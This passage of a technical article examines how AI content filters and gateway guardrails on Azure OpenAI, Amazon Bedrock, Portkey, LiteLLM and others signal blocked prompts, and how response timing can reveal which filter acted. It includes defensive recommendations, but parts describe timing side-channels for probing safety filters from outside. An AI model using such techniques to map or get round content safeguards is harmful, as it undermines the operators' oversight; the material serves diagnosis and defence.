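If the service sends every rejection exactly 15 s after the request, repeating the request doesn't reveal which filter acted, because there is no random delay to average out. The fixed time has to be longer than the slowest filter ever takes, or some rejections will still take noticeably longer than the rest.

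With this delay, a person whose harmless prompt happens to contain a listed word would wait 15 s for an error that was ready after 0.2 s, and would wait again after each attempt to reword it. People who get a picture needn't wait any longer, because the operator only wants to hide which filter caused a rejection, not the rejection itself. To keep the timing from revealing whether a filter acted at all, the service would have to delay successful replies too, which Schmitt and Schinzel had considered impractical for websites. If pictures typically took 12 s and the fixed time were 20 s, a typical user would wait 8 s longer.

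As a compromise, Villa and colleagues recommend delaying rejections so that they take about as long as successful requests, rather than as long as the slowest ones. To show that a service could generate such delays, they fitted standard probability curves to their successful response times: a log-normal curve for DALL·E 2 and gamma curves for DALL·E 3. The curves did not differ significantly from the data in any of the three cases (p = 0.894 for DALL·E 2, 0.190 for DALL·E 3 in the API and 0.108 in ChatGPT). Delays based on a curve fitted during quiet hours could still reveal rejections during busy ones, when real pictures take longer.

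The recommended delay also needs an exception for rejections of finished pictures, which have already taken the full generation time. Suppose that successful replies take 10 s or 14 s with equal probability. Early rejections held until a time picked at random from these two would average 12 s. If the service also held rejected pictures this way, each would go out at the later of its generation time and the randomly picked time, which averages 13 s. Repeated requests would reveal the difference. Without the extra delay, rejected pictures would take as long as successful ones, since both go through the same check.

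An operator can also equalize the work done on each prompt instead of the reply time. *De-Anonymizing Text by Fingerprinting Language Generation* (2020) does this for a text-generation loop whose running time depended on how many candidate tokens the model kept. The revised loop always goes through every token. The paper acknowledges that such defences add running time, and that small differences can remain because some processors take longer over certain numbers. A prompt filter could similarly finish all its text checks even after one has rejected the prompt. This would hide which text check rejected it, but not whether the rejection came from a text check or an image check.

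Caching rejections saves computing without delaying users. Once a prompt is rejected, repeats don't reach the filters until the cache entry expires, so a sender can't reduce the timing noise by repeating the prompt. The time limit also keeps a mistaken rejection from becoming permanent. A sender can still compare single timings across many different prompts, which would probably be enough to separate the two groups when the difference is as clear as in DALL·E 2.

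## How Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock report a blocked prompt

Villa and colleagues had to rely on response times because DALL·E 3's API gave generic error messages. Two large cloud services give customers more information. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, returns an HTTP error when it blocks a prompt. Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies on Amazon's cloud platform AWS, returns a success status and reports the block in the response body.

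### The error for a blocked prompt on Azure

Azure's standard filter rates each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a scale of safe, low, medium and high. By default it blocks anything rated medium or high. Optional classifiers give a yes or no for other problems, such as attempts to override the model's instructions. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a guide from 2024, has an example of the resulting error, shortened here:

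```
HTTP/1.1 400 Bad Request

{"error": {
  "message": "The response was filtered due to the prompt ...",
  "param": "prompt",
  "code": "content_filter",
  "status": 400,
  "innererror": {
    "code": "ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation",
    "content_filter_result": {
      "violence": {"filtered": true, "severity": "medium"},
      "sexual": {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"}}}}}
```

| Field | Meaning |
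|---|---|
| `message` | An explanation for people. It begins with "The response was filtered", although the filter objected to the prompt. |
| `param` | The part of the request that caused the error |
| `code` | The reason in a form that programs can check |
| `status` | A copy of the HTTP status, for programs that receive only the body |
| `innererror.code` | A more specific reason: the prompt broke the content policy |
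| `content_filter_result` | One entry per category, with its rating and whether that category led to the block |

The last field is most useful when a block is mistaken because, unlike the status code, it shows which category triggered the filter. dw-eastwind (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, described a purchasing system that received this error after a customer searched for a gas detection tube, a common piece of workplace safety equipment. The filter had rated every category safe except one related to physical harm, which it rated medium. The developer suspected that a chemical name in the product's title had triggered the block.

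The layout of the error varies somewhat. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a newer version of the guide, shows a shorter error without `innererror`. The documentation also switches between `content_filter_result` and `content_filter_results`, and between `self-harm` and `self_harm`. A program that counts blocks should therefore check `code`, which appears in both versions.

The status and the words "content filter" in the message aren't reliable signs that a filter blocked a prompt. *Your request contains invalid content filter policy* (Khazraie Zamanpour, 2026) reports that every model one customer used began to return a 400 with that message on 31 March 2026. The error came from the account's configuration rather than from a filter flagging any of the prompts, and new filter settings fixed it.

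### A blocked answer on Azure

If the prompt passes but the filter objects to the model's answer, Azure returns a 200. The sign of the block is the `finish_reason`, which is normally "stop" when the model has ended its answer or "length" when it has reached a limit. A user of Helicone, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI applications, posted a real case in Helicone's *We noticed this issue happening a couple of time*. Its main fields were:

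```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK

{"choices": [{"finish_reason": "content_filter"}],
 "prompt_filter_results": [{"content_filter_results": {
    "violence": {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"}}}],
 "usage": {"prompt_tokens": 715, "completion_tokens": 120}}
```

The `prompt_filter_results` field holds the ratings for the prompt, which are all safe in this case. The `usage` field shows 120 generated tokens, so the model had run. The user had expected a 400 error and posted one for comparison.

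When an application requests several answers at once, each has its own `finish_reason`, so a single reply can contain both a blocked answer and a normal one. In Microsoft's example, the first answer's `finish_reason` is "length" and the second's is "content_filter". A blocked answer is usually empty, but a long one may include part of its text.

Azure has two modes for streamed answers. By default, it holds back the text until the filter has checked it, then sends it in chunks. With the asynchronous filter, it sends each token immediately and checks the text afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the signal for a block arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In Microsoft's sample, a request for song lyrics, the filter's report covers characters 65 to 1,056. The user has already received the text when the stream ends with "content_filter" and a note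 that the filter detected protected text.

The mode also affects timing. In the default mode, no text is sent until a chunk has filled and passed the check, so the time to first token is longer and later tokens arrive in bursts. Two deployments of the same model can therefore look like different models when judged by timing alone. In Microsoft's asynchronous sample, the first event contains the ratings for the prompt and no text, the second contains only the label "assistant", and the third contains the first word. A timer that stops at the first event would record how long the prompt check took instead of the time to first token.

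If the content filter is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without it and puts a `content_filter_error` in the reply. Someone who repeats a blocked prompt and gets an answer should check for this error before concluding that the filter's decisions are random.

### Whether the model starts before Azure returns the 400

The `content_filter` error shows that Azure's filter flagged the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the model never processed it. Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, described a vaccination helpline whose callers could ask whether vaccines were safe but got an error when they asked whether vaccines cause autism. Rota and a volunteer moderator both concluded that the filter had acted before generation because no text came back and the API failed immediately, though neither gave a response time.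 A service that had started the model and discarded its output would have returned the same error.

Microsoft's 2024 guide says that customers pay for a prompt that ends in a 400, and that "due to the asynchronous nature of the content filtering system" they pay for both prompt and completion tokens. This gives some reason to think that the model had begun to answer before the request was blocked, because a charge for completion tokens makes little sense otherwise. The newer *Content streaming* lists only "prompt evaluation" as the charge for a 400, though the sentence above that list still mentions both kinds of token. Another Microsoft page describes filtering as synchronous but doesn't give the order of the steps. Microsoft may have changed the system, the price or only the wording.

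The response time of a blocked prompt doesn't indicate whether the filter ran before the model or alongside it, because in both cases the error can be sent as soon as the filter has decided. In the invented example from the first section, the block takes 0.23 s either way.

Requests that pass are more informative. If the model waits for the filter, the first token arrives after 0.65 s. If both start together, the filter finishes while the model is still working through the prompt, and the first token arrives after 0.5 s. A customer whom Microsoft allows to switch off the prompt filter could use this difference. Without the filter, the first token would arrive 0.15 s sooner if the two had run one after the other, and at the same time as before if they had run together. (The answer filter would have to stay as it was, because its buffering also delays the first token.)

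For most practical purposes, it matters little whether the model had started running when the filter blocked the prompt. Rota's helpline needed a different filter decision either way. There is also no reason to count a block as a model refusal in a benchmark if the service discarded the model's output unread. But a strict count of upstream blocks can include every 400 from Azure only if we assume that the filter finishes before the model starts.

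### Three headers in Azure's replies

Headers might seem a better place to look for traces of the model. Journey of the Geek's *Azure OpenAI Service* (2024), a post on a blog about Microsoft's cloud, reproduces the headers of an ordinary answered request. Three of them look relevant to blocks:

```
x-ms-rai-invoked: true
azureml-model-session: turbo-0301-57d7036d
apim-request-id: 01e06cdc-...
```

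The "rai" in the first header probably stands for "responsible AI", as in the error code `ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation`. If so, "true" means the filter ran. It can't mean the filter blocked the request, since this request received an answer. A program that treated the header as a sign of a block would count ordinary answers as blocks.

The second header is more promising. Its value looks like the name of a GPT-3.5 Turbo version followed by an identifier, so Azure may add it when a particular copy of a model handles a request. If Azure omitted it after blocking a prompt, its absence would be evidence that the request never reached the model. No source shows whether Azure omits it. The blog post covers only answered requests, and Microsoft's filtering guides show status codes and bodies but not headers.

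Customers could find out by comparing the response headers for answered, blocked and malformed requests on their own deployment. If the header were missing from the blocked and malformed cases, it would probably come from the model's side of the service. If a blocked prompt returned the header, the model might have started, or Azure might assign requests to a model before the filter has finished. Customers would first need to check that current replies still contain the header, because the capture dates from May 2024 and an old model.

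The third header, `apim-request-id`, identifies the request. Microsoft's API reference lists it for both successful and failed calls to its batch service, so its presence doesn't indicate whether a prompt was blocked. The account owner can use the ID to find the request in Azure's logs. According to Journey of the Geek, the log entry gives the request's duration, the model's name and version, and whether the reply was streamed. An error without this header might have come from other equipment along the way, such as the company's own gateway.

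Developers can easily overlook all three. OpenAI's Python library normally returns only the body of a reply, converted into an object, so developers have to request the raw response to see the headers.

### Refusals that the fields don't explain

Customers have also reported refusals on Azure that fit neither documented form. In *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with*, Xinyu He (2026) reports that a GPT-5.4 deployment began in April 2026 to reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." even to the message "hi", although nobody had changed the application's code or instructions. A Microsoft moderator later wrote that the problem seemed to come from the content filter's settings. If so, a filter fault produced what looked like a model refusal. But that does not fully explain why the problem had gone away when the developer turned off a web search tool.

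Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, got the same sentence from GPT-4.1 with all content filters switched off, after sending the Japanese word "dorayaki" (a filled pancake). A moderator thought the model itself had probably refused. But the reply's status was "incomplete", whereas the same word in a different script gave "complete". A model that declines a request has finished its answer, so the status should normally be "complete". "Incomplete" fits an interrupted answer better, though Yoshioka's program didn't print the reason for that status.

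That reason can be "content_filter", as a developer on Microsoft's community forum found with Deep Research, a tool that searches and reads documents over many steps before it writes a report. Some runs ended as incomplete after a good deal of work, and the developer couldn't tell whether the filter had blocked a prompt or an answer. The two are hard to separate here because text the tool fetches in one step becomes part of the prompt for the next. A late block would then show that the model had run earlier, but not that it had processed the blocked text.

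*Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a third case, in which harmless requests about medical appointments and job listings received the same refusal even though Mujtaba had set the filters to their most permissive standard level. The refusals stopped when the deployment moved to another Azure region. Another user on the thread guessed that busy servers had fallen back on a stock refusal, but nobody tested this. This is a reason to collect a baseline from the same region as the suspect request. Azure names the region in the `x-ms-region` header.

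### A success status on Bedrock

On Bedrock, customers set up their own guardrails from several kinds of policy, including content filters, forbidden topics and lists of words. They also write the message that replaces a blocked prompt or answer. AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes the format of a reply. Here is a shortened version for a blocked prompt, with invented values:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK

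{"completion": "Sorry, I can't help with that request.",
 "amazon-bedrock-guardrailAction": "INTERVENED",
 "amazon-bedrock-trace": {"guardrail": {"input": {"shop-guardrail": {
    "contentPolicy": {"filters": [
       {"type": "VIOLENCE", "confidence": "HIGH", "action": "BLOCKED"}]},
    "invocationMetrics": {"guardrailProcessingLatency": 290}}}}}}
```

The customer's message appears where the model's answer would normally be. An application that ignores the other fields will display it as if the model had written it.

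The field `amazon-bedrock-guardrailAction` is either "INTERVENED" or "NONE". "INTERVENED" means that the guardrail acted, but it doesn't show whether the guardrail blocked the prompt, blocked the answer, or only masked part of the text. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a guardrail can mask personal details, for example by replacing a name with {NAME}. The user then receives the model's answer with a few words replaced.

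The trace contains the missing information, but Bedrock includes it only if the application requests it with the `X-Amzn-Bedrock-Trace` header. Its `input` part describes the check on the prompt, and its `outputs` part describes the check on the answer. A third part, `modelOutput`, contains the answer that the guardrail blocked, so any text there means the model ran.

An entry can also appear in the trace when nothing was blocked. In detect mode, the guardrail reports what it finds but lets the text through, so customers can test a policy before enforcing it. The `action` beside each entry shows what the guardrail did. For personal details, for example, it is "BLOCKED" or "ANONYMIZED". In a streamed reply, the trace arrives only with the last chunk.

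The trace can also contain the guardrail's processing time, which outsiders normally have to estimate. AWS's *GuardrailInvocationMetrics* defines `guardrailProcessingLatency` as an optional whole number and doesn't give a unit. Suppose the reply above took 0.41 s in total. If its latency value of 290 is in milliseconds, 0.12 s remains for the network and everything else. If harmless requests to the same model never return in less than 0.9 s, the model hardly had time to write an answer. The subtraction is less useful if Bedrock starts the model alongside the guardrail, because the two times then overlap.

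The guardrail checks a prompt against all its policies at the same time, so rejection times might not reveal separate checks the way they did in DALL·E 2. If the guardrail waits for every policy to finish, a block by a word list could take as long as one by a slower content filter. AWS doesn't specify whether the guardrail waits or stops at the first violation.

### Zero tokens and the bill

Token counts can be evidence of whether a model ran. The business software company Infor offers its customers access to language models through Bedrock, and Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* has an example of a blocked prompt:

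```
{"content": "Blocked due to policy violation.",
 "model": "CLAUDE",
 "token_usage": {"input": 0, "output": 0, "total": 0, "billed": true},
 "guardrail_info": {"type": "VIOLENCE",
    "input_flagged": true, "output_flagged": false}}
```

The reply names a model, Claude, but all the token counts are zero. The prompt can't have been empty, since the guardrail detected violence in it, so the input count presumably measures only what the model processed, which would be nothing. The two flags support this reading, because they show that the guardrail detected a problem in the input and not in the output.

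The zeros are still weaker evidence than the 120 completion tokens in Helicone's example. A model must have run to generate 120 tokens, but Infor's software, which assembles this reply from what Bedrock returns, may fill in zeros when the counts are missing. The crude measure of speed from the first section also can't be used here, because it would divide the response time by zero.

Infor's `billed` field is "true" even though the request has no tokens, and Infor doesn't define the field on that page. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer whose prompt is blocked pays for the guardrail's check but not for the model, so the field may refer to the price of the check. It may instead show only that billing was switched on for the request.

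AWS says that when a guardrail blocks the input, the model's inference "is discarded". This could mean that Bedrock cancels the call before the model starts, or that it throws away a result the model has begun to produce. The absence of a charge fits both readings, because AWS could choose not to bill for discarded work. So neither the bill nor the zero counts can prove that the model was idle. A charge for inference is more informative, because AWS makes one when the guardrail blocks the answer after the model has generated it.

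| | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked prompt | 400 with code `content_filter` | 200 with `INTERVENED` and the customer's message |
| Blocked answer | 200 with `finish_reason` set to `content_filter` | 200 with `INTERVENED` and the customer's message |
| How to tell the two apart | Status code | Trace, if the application requested it |
| Charge for a blocked prompt | Prompt evaluation; in the 2024 guide, completion tokens too | Guardrail check only |
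| Charge for a blocked answer | Prompt and completion tokens | Both guardrail checks and the model |

On Bedrock, a customer with access to the bill can sometimes tell whether the prompt or the answer was blocked, because the customer pays for the model's work only if the block came after the model answered. This works best with a batch of identical test requests on an otherwise unused account, since the cost of a single request is hard to pick out among other charges.

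### What reaches the user of an application

The two designs tend to fail differently when developers forget to handle blocked prompts. On Azure, the 400 error interrupts the program. A Microsoft code sample catches the error and prints its message, so the user sees that the prompt triggered Azure's content management policy. Most companies would probably replace that text with something friendlier. Rota's helpline ran the same fallback routine for this error as for other failures, so callers could not tell that a filter was involved.

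A blocked prompt on Bedrock doesn't raise an error, so a developer who never checks `amazon-bedrock-guardrailAction` may not notice the blocks. A dashboard that counts HTTP errors would include Azure's blocked prompts but miss Bedrock's.

An application can rename Bedrock's fields and still return useful information. Infor's reply, for example, replaces `amazon-bedrock-guardrailAction` with `input_flagged` and `output_flagged`, which indicate whether the input or the output was flagged. Bedrock's "INTERVENED" value doesn't distinguish between the two. Someone who searched Infor's reply for Bedrock's field names would find no sign of a block.

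A gateway can also change the status code. According to another Microsoft page, the company's API Management gateway can run its own content check and return a 403 for a blocked prompt or answer, so a 403 can mean the same kind of decision that Azure OpenAI reports with a 400. The LiteLLM gateway passes on the provider's original headers, according to LiteLLM's *Response Headers*, but they reach the browser only if the application's developers forward them from its server.

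## Gateways: status codes, the order of checks, and measured delays

A company that reaches Azure OpenAI or Bedrock through a gateway can add its own checks there. Gateway products report blocks differently, so the same decision about the same prompt produces different status codes at different companies. The products also differ in when they run checks, which affects what one can infer from a fast reply.

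### One decision, several codes

Suppose a company bans e-mail addresses in prompts to outside models and uses Portkey (now called Prisma AIRS AI Gateway) to check for them. If an employee's prompt contains one, the employee's program may receive a 446, a status code that HTTP doesn't define. According to Portkey's *Guardrails*, a 446 means that the gateway denied the request because it failed a check. A 246 means that the request failed a check but went through because the operator only wanted to record the failure. Under HTTP's rule for unfamiliar codes, clients should treat a 446 like a 400 and a 246 like a 200, so many programs probably never notice a 246.

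By default, Portkey runs the check alongside the request and records the result only in the log, so neither a 246 nor a 446 appears. Portkey returns a 246 only if the operator makes the request wait for the check, and a 446 only if the operator also turns on denial.

WSO2, a maker of software for managing APIs, uses 446 as well but puts more in the body. Here is a shortened reply in the format that WSO2's *Guardrail Error Response* describes, with an invented guardrail name:

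```
HTTP/1.1 446

{"code": "900514",
 "type": "REGEX_GUARDRAIL",
 "message": {
    "interveningGuardrail": "no-email-addresses",
    "action": "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED",
    "direction": "REQUEST"}}
```

The `direction` field is "REQUEST" for a blocked prompt and "RESPONSE" for a blocked answer. Operators can edit the template for the body, so some companies' replies may lack the field.

With LiteLLM, the status code for a block depends on which guardrail the operator uses. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* shows a 500 when a check the operator wrote in Python blocks a request. Blocks by guardrails from two security companies, Lakera and Akto, return a 400 and a 403 respectively, according to LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* and *Akto*. An update can also change the code, as when version 1.89.3 of LiteLLM switched blocks by another product, AIM, from 500 to 400. A company that counted 500s to track AIM's blocks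 would have missed them after the update.

The error message doesn't always show whether a request was stopped before it reached the model. In one of LiteLLM's examples, a user asks what coffee is, the model answers, and a check on the answer finds the word "coffee". The user gets a 500 error with the message "Guardrail failed Coffee Detected". Since the prompt also contained the word, the user can't tell from the message whether the check read the prompt or the answer.

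The gateway in MLflow, an open-source platform for machine learning, reports a guardrail block as a 400 with the code `INVALID_PARAMETER_VALUE`. The code suggests a malformed request, but the message includes the guardrail's name. Cloudflare, which runs a network for delivering and protecting websites, lists separate error codes in *Set up Guardrails*, 2016 for a blocked prompt and 2017 for a blocked answer.

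| Gateway | Blocked prompt | Blocked answer | Where to look for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portkey | 446 | 446 | `hook_results` in the body |
| WSO2 | 446 | 446 | `direction` in the body |
| LiteLLM | 400, 403 or 500 | 400, 403 or 500 | The message, if it is specific enough |
| Cloudflare | Error code 2016 | Error code 2017 | The error code |

A status code can also come from the provider behind the gateway. Portkey forwards provider errors, so if a prompt passes the company's own checks but fails Azure's filter, the caller should receive Azure's 400.

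### Why a 446 can follow an answer

Portkey's setting for denying requests applies to checks on both prompts and answers. If it blocks an answer, Portkey returns status code 446, the same code it returns for a request blocked before reaching the model.

The `hook_results` object in the response body can show whether a request was stopped before it reached the model. It lists checks on the prompt under `before_request_hooks` and checks on the answer under `after_request_hooks`, each with a verdict and a time stamp. In Portkey's sample, someone asks when a flight lands. The prompt checks are stamped 08:00:59.492 and the answer checks 08:01:02.229. In the 2.7 s between them, the model wrote a 46-word answer saying it had no real-time flight information. If a prompt check had stopped the request, there would have been no answer to check, and so no second time stamp.

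A 446 is less ambiguous on a streamed request, where it comes from a check on the prompt. According to Portkey, a failed prompt check returns the 446 before any text is sent, while checks on the answer run after the stream has ended and only report their results.

Operators can also set Portkey to retry a request when an answer fails a check. The sender then waits while the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The header `x-portkey-retry-attempt-count` gives the number of retries, so its value is 3 after four calls. With the invented figures from the first section, four full answers and their checks would take about 26 s instead of 6.63 s. A sender who didn't look at the header might blame the delay on a slow model or a busy server.

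### Before, alongside or after the model call

LiteLLM lets operators choose when a guardrail runs. A `pre_call` guardrail checks the prompt before the gateway calls the model, a `during_call` guardrail checks the prompt during the model call, and a `post_call` guardrail runs after the model has responded.

The timelines below use the figures from the first section: 0.08 s for the network round trip, 0.15 s for the check, 0.4 s for queueing and prompt processing, and 6 s for a 300-token answer. They leave out the travel time between the gateway and the model.

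With a `pre_call` check, the request reaches the gateway at 0.04 s, and the check starts. The check flags the prompt at 0.19 s, and the error reaches the sender at 0.23 s without the model ever having run.

during_call
  0.04 s   The request reaches the gateway. The check and
           the model call start together.
  0.19 s   The check flags the prompt.
  0.23 s   The error reaches the sender.
  0.44 s   The model starts to write.
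  6.44 s   The model finishes an answer that nobody receives.

post_call
  0.04 s   The request reaches the gateway, which calls the model.
  0.44 s   The model starts to write.
  6.44 s   The model finishes, and the check starts.
  6.59 s   The check flags the answer.
  6.63 s   The error reaches the sender.
```

The sender gets an error after 0.23 s in both `pre_call` and `during_call` mode, but in `during_call` mode the request did reach the model. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, on a guardrail from the security company Gray Swan, explains that the gateway starts the check and the model call together with the Python function `asyncio.gather`. If the check fails, this function passes the error on immediately but doesn't cancel the model call, so the operator pays for the whole answer.

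This is the main case in which a fast reply misleads. The blocking boundary at web firewalls assumed that a reply that arrives too early can't contain the application's work. That still holds here, since the error contains nothing from the model, but the model may still have done work. Strictly speaking, this is an output block, because the gateway withholds an answer that the model went on to write, even though the check read only the prompt.

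It is also uncertain whether the model runs in this mode. LiteLLM describes the check and the model call as concurrent "with no barrier between the two", so a very quick check, such as a search for forbidden words, might finish before the gateway sends the request to the model.

Operators may well use `during_call` for blocking. The Gray Swan instructions recommend the mode only for monitoring, not for blocking, but the sample configuration for Lakera uses it with blocking on. The sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Guardrails* has a guardrail named "aporia-pre-guard" that runs in `during_call` mode. That name can appear in the response header `x-litellm-applied-guardrails`, and a sender who sees it could easily think the check ran before the model call.

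The operator can find out whether the model ran on a blocked request from the provider's usage records, which should show tokens if it did. If the gateway permits it, a sender can more simply check the guardrail's mode in an ordinary reply. With `include_guardrail_response` set to true, LiteLLM adds a record of each check to the reply, including its mode and duration. The mode is a setting that doesn't depend on the prompt, so a harmless request through the same guardrail is enough to find it. Streamed replies don't include the record.

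Without this record, the sender can use the timing of harmless requests instead, as on Azure. Fiddler, another company with a guardrail for LiteLLM, points out that the model's response time hides the delay of a check that runs alongside it. The 0.15 s this saves is hard to detect in answers of varying length, and the sender would also need to know how fast the service is without the check.

LiteLLM adds the prefix `llm_provider-` to headers that it passes back from the provider, so an error with such a header would be good evidence that the provider had responded. An error without one is weak evidence that the model didn't run, because in `during_call` mode the gateway can return the error before the provider has sent anything back.

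Checks on answers also change the timing of a stream. Some of LiteLLM's built-in guardrails hold back all text until the complete answer has passed, so the time to first token is about as long as the whole generation. LiteLLM's Akto integration by default pauses the stream at every fifth piece of text to wait for a verdict. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* explains that on some of its addresses the gateway collects the whole answer, checks it and delivers it in one piece, even though the client asked for a stream. A real 300-token answer then has a time per generated token close to zero, which the first section listed as a sign of a canned message.

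### How long the checks take

The 0.15 s in these examples is invented, and real checks range from well under that to several times as long.

The proxy that Koutidis and colleagues built with NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, is at the slow end of the range. It took 0.5 s for blocked inputs (one model call) and 10 to 15 s for passed ones (three calls in a row). They ran everything on a single Apple M4 Max computer, using a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), so a faster machine would give shorter times.

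The number of calls explains only part of the gap. The median call without the guardrail took 0.31 s, so three such calls would take less than a second, but the median through the proxy was 14.14 s. If the input check takes about 0.5 s for clean inputs too, the other two calls account for roughly 9.5 to 14.5 s. Koutidis and colleagues attribute the extra time to the prompts and generated text that each check adds. Times for passed inputs varied widely, and one in twenty took more than 27.41 s, but even the quick ones took many times as long as blocked ones.

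*Persona Guardrail*, from the ride-hailing company Uber, describes a much faster check. Its designers wanted 100 ms or less because customers wait for both the input check and the output check. They found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which they had to reach over the network, couldn't meet that limit consistently, so they compared models that they could run themselves:

| Model doing the check | Median time |
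|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms |

The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The chosen model is nearly four times the size of Qwen3-8B but took little more than half as long, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. A sender therefore can't infer the checking model's size from the delay. The median checking time is about 95 ms for a blocked request, which goes through one check, and about 190 ms for a passed request, which goes through both. The agent's response time is added to the delay for passed requests.

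Cloudflare says that its guardrails typically add about 500 ms to a request. This is an estimate, not a published measurement, and Cloudflare does not specify whether it covers the prompt check alone or the answer check too. The checks use Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B. The gateway splits long prompts into pieces and checks each one, so long prompts can take longer, though not in proportion to their length. A sender who compares a long suspect prompt with short harmless ones may mistake this extra time for a sign that the language model ran.

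These figures show that no single cutoff works for all gateways. A rule that counted every reply under 0.3 s as blocked would catch a typical block by Uber's guardrail on a fast network but miss blocks by the NeMo proxy. Guardrails that write out a long analysis before each verdict can even be slower than the model they protect. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call these the dominant type in recent research on AI agent safety.

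One service can also produce blocks at several speeds. Koutidis and colleagues tested a filter in front of their proxy that looks for suspicious formatting without calling any model. It caught 50 of the 200 malicious inputs, presumably within milliseconds, while most of the others would still have taken about 0.5 s. In another test, a smaller model screened each input and sent only the suspicious ones to the full proxy. The median dropped to 0.18 s, but a malicious input had to go through two checks before the proxy rejected it, which would take about 0.7 s if the times simply add up. (The 0.18 s doesn't include a main answer. The average was 1.15 calls per input, so most inputs got only the screening call.)

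Operators who use LiteLLM can time their own checks with the test field `mock_response`, which makes the gateway return a prepared text instead of calling the model. The response time then covers the network, the gateway and the checks, so it gives a baseline for replies in which no model ran. LiteLLM can also report how long the request spent at the gateway in the header `x-litellm-response-duration-ms`. This figure excludes delays on the sender's connection.

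### When the checking service fails

A guardrail that depends on a separate model can fail when that model is down, and the gateway must then either reject the request or let it through unchecked. Cloudflare's gateway blocks the request if the operator has set at least one content category to "block". If the operator has only set categories to "flag", the request proceeds unchecked. A harmless question can therefore be blocked because the checking model didn't respond, and neither error code 2016 nor 2017 is specific to this case.

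LiteLLM's Akto integration returns a 403 for a request that Akto flags and, under the default settings, a 503 for one that Akto can't check. The gateway waits up to 5 s for Akto to respond. In the invented example, a request stopped by this timeout would return after 5.08 s, compared with 1.13 s for a model refusal, so timing alone would wrongly suggest that the request had reached the model.

The 503 doesn't prove that the request was stopped before it reached the model either, because LiteLLM also returns it when Akto fails while checking a finished answer. An overloaded server can also return a 503.

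Other guardrails let requests through by default when the check has an error. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* gives a default time limit of 30 s for Gray Swan's check, after which an error doesn't stop the request. If the check runs before the model call, a sender could wait half a minute for an ordinary answer. The gateway company TrueFoundry has one setting that blocks requests on errors and another that blocks them only on violations.

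A check can fail without affecting the request. In one of Portkey's samples, a mistake in the operator's search pattern causes an error and a failed verdict for the check, but the guardrail as a whole still passes and the request continues. A count of blocks from `hook_results` should therefore use the guardrail's verdict and its `deny` setting, not the verdicts of individual checks.

The best test for an outage is to send a few harmless prompts at the same time and by the same route. If they also fail, the content of the suspect prompt probably didn't cause the failure. If they get answers, an outage is less likely, though a brief one may have ended in the meantime.

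### Answers from a gateway's cache

Gateways can store answers and return them when the same request comes in again. The new request never reaches the model, but nothing has blocked it. (Model services also have prompt caches, which save only the work of processing a prompt and still generate a new answer.)

A stored refusal can be mistaken for an upstream block because it returns so quickly. Suppose a model declines a prompt in 1.13 s and the gateway keeps the reply. The next person to send that prompt might get the same reply after 0.10 s, sooner than the guardrail's block at 0.23 s in the example. The model did write that text, but for the earlier request, and any original token counts stored with the reply also belong to that request.

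Cloudflare's *Caching* describes a cache that is off by default and normally requires an exact match. The gateway computes a key from the provider, the model, the access credentials and the full text of the request, so changing one character produces a new entry. Developers can also choose the key themselves, and requests that share a key get the same stored answer. The header `cf-aig-cache-status` is "HIT" when the reply came from the cache and "MISS" when it didn't.

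Portkey has a second kind of cache that also answers prompts similar to earlier ones. It turns each prompt into an embedding and returns a stored answer if the prompt's similarity to an earlier one exceeds a threshold, 0.95 by default. According to Portkey's *Cache (Simple & Semantic)*, cached replies can be up to 20 times faster, and entries last seven days by default. The comparison ignores the developer's standing instructions to the model, so a developer who loosens overly strict instructions could keep seeing old refusals for days, even after rewording the question. The header `x-portkey-cache-status` would show "SEMANTIC HIT" for these replies.

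Caches can also distort a baseline. If a sender times the same harmless prompt 100 times, 99 of the replies may come from the cache, and the minimum would then measure the cache's delay instead of the model's. Using different harmless prompts prevents this with an exact-match cache, but a similarity cache may still match prompts that resemble one another. Cloudflare and Portkey both accept a request header that forces a fresh answer.

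Caching can also make reply times inconsistent. LiteLLM's *Caching* warns that an in-memory cache belongs to one worker process, so a gateway with four workers keeps four caches. A repeated prompt is then slow the first time it reaches each worker and fast afterwards. Over a few attempts, this can look like a guardrail that blocks the prompt only sometimes. LiteLLM marks cached replies with the header `x-litellm-cache-key`, so the sender can check whether a fast reply came from the cache.

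## Prompt caching audits and the noise in response times

A model service's prompt cache lets the model start writing sooner but, unlike a gateway's cache, doesn't replace the model's answer. A reply can therefore be unusually fast even though nothing intercepted the request. Researchers have audited prompt caches from outside by timing responses, and their method shows how much evidence it takes to establish a small timing difference on a commercial service.

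### How a repeated opening speeds up a reply

Before a model writes anything, it calculates intermediate values for each token of the prompt. In most language models, the values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening have the same values for that opening. A service that uses prompt caching stores these values after the first request and reuses them for the second, which shortens the time to first token.

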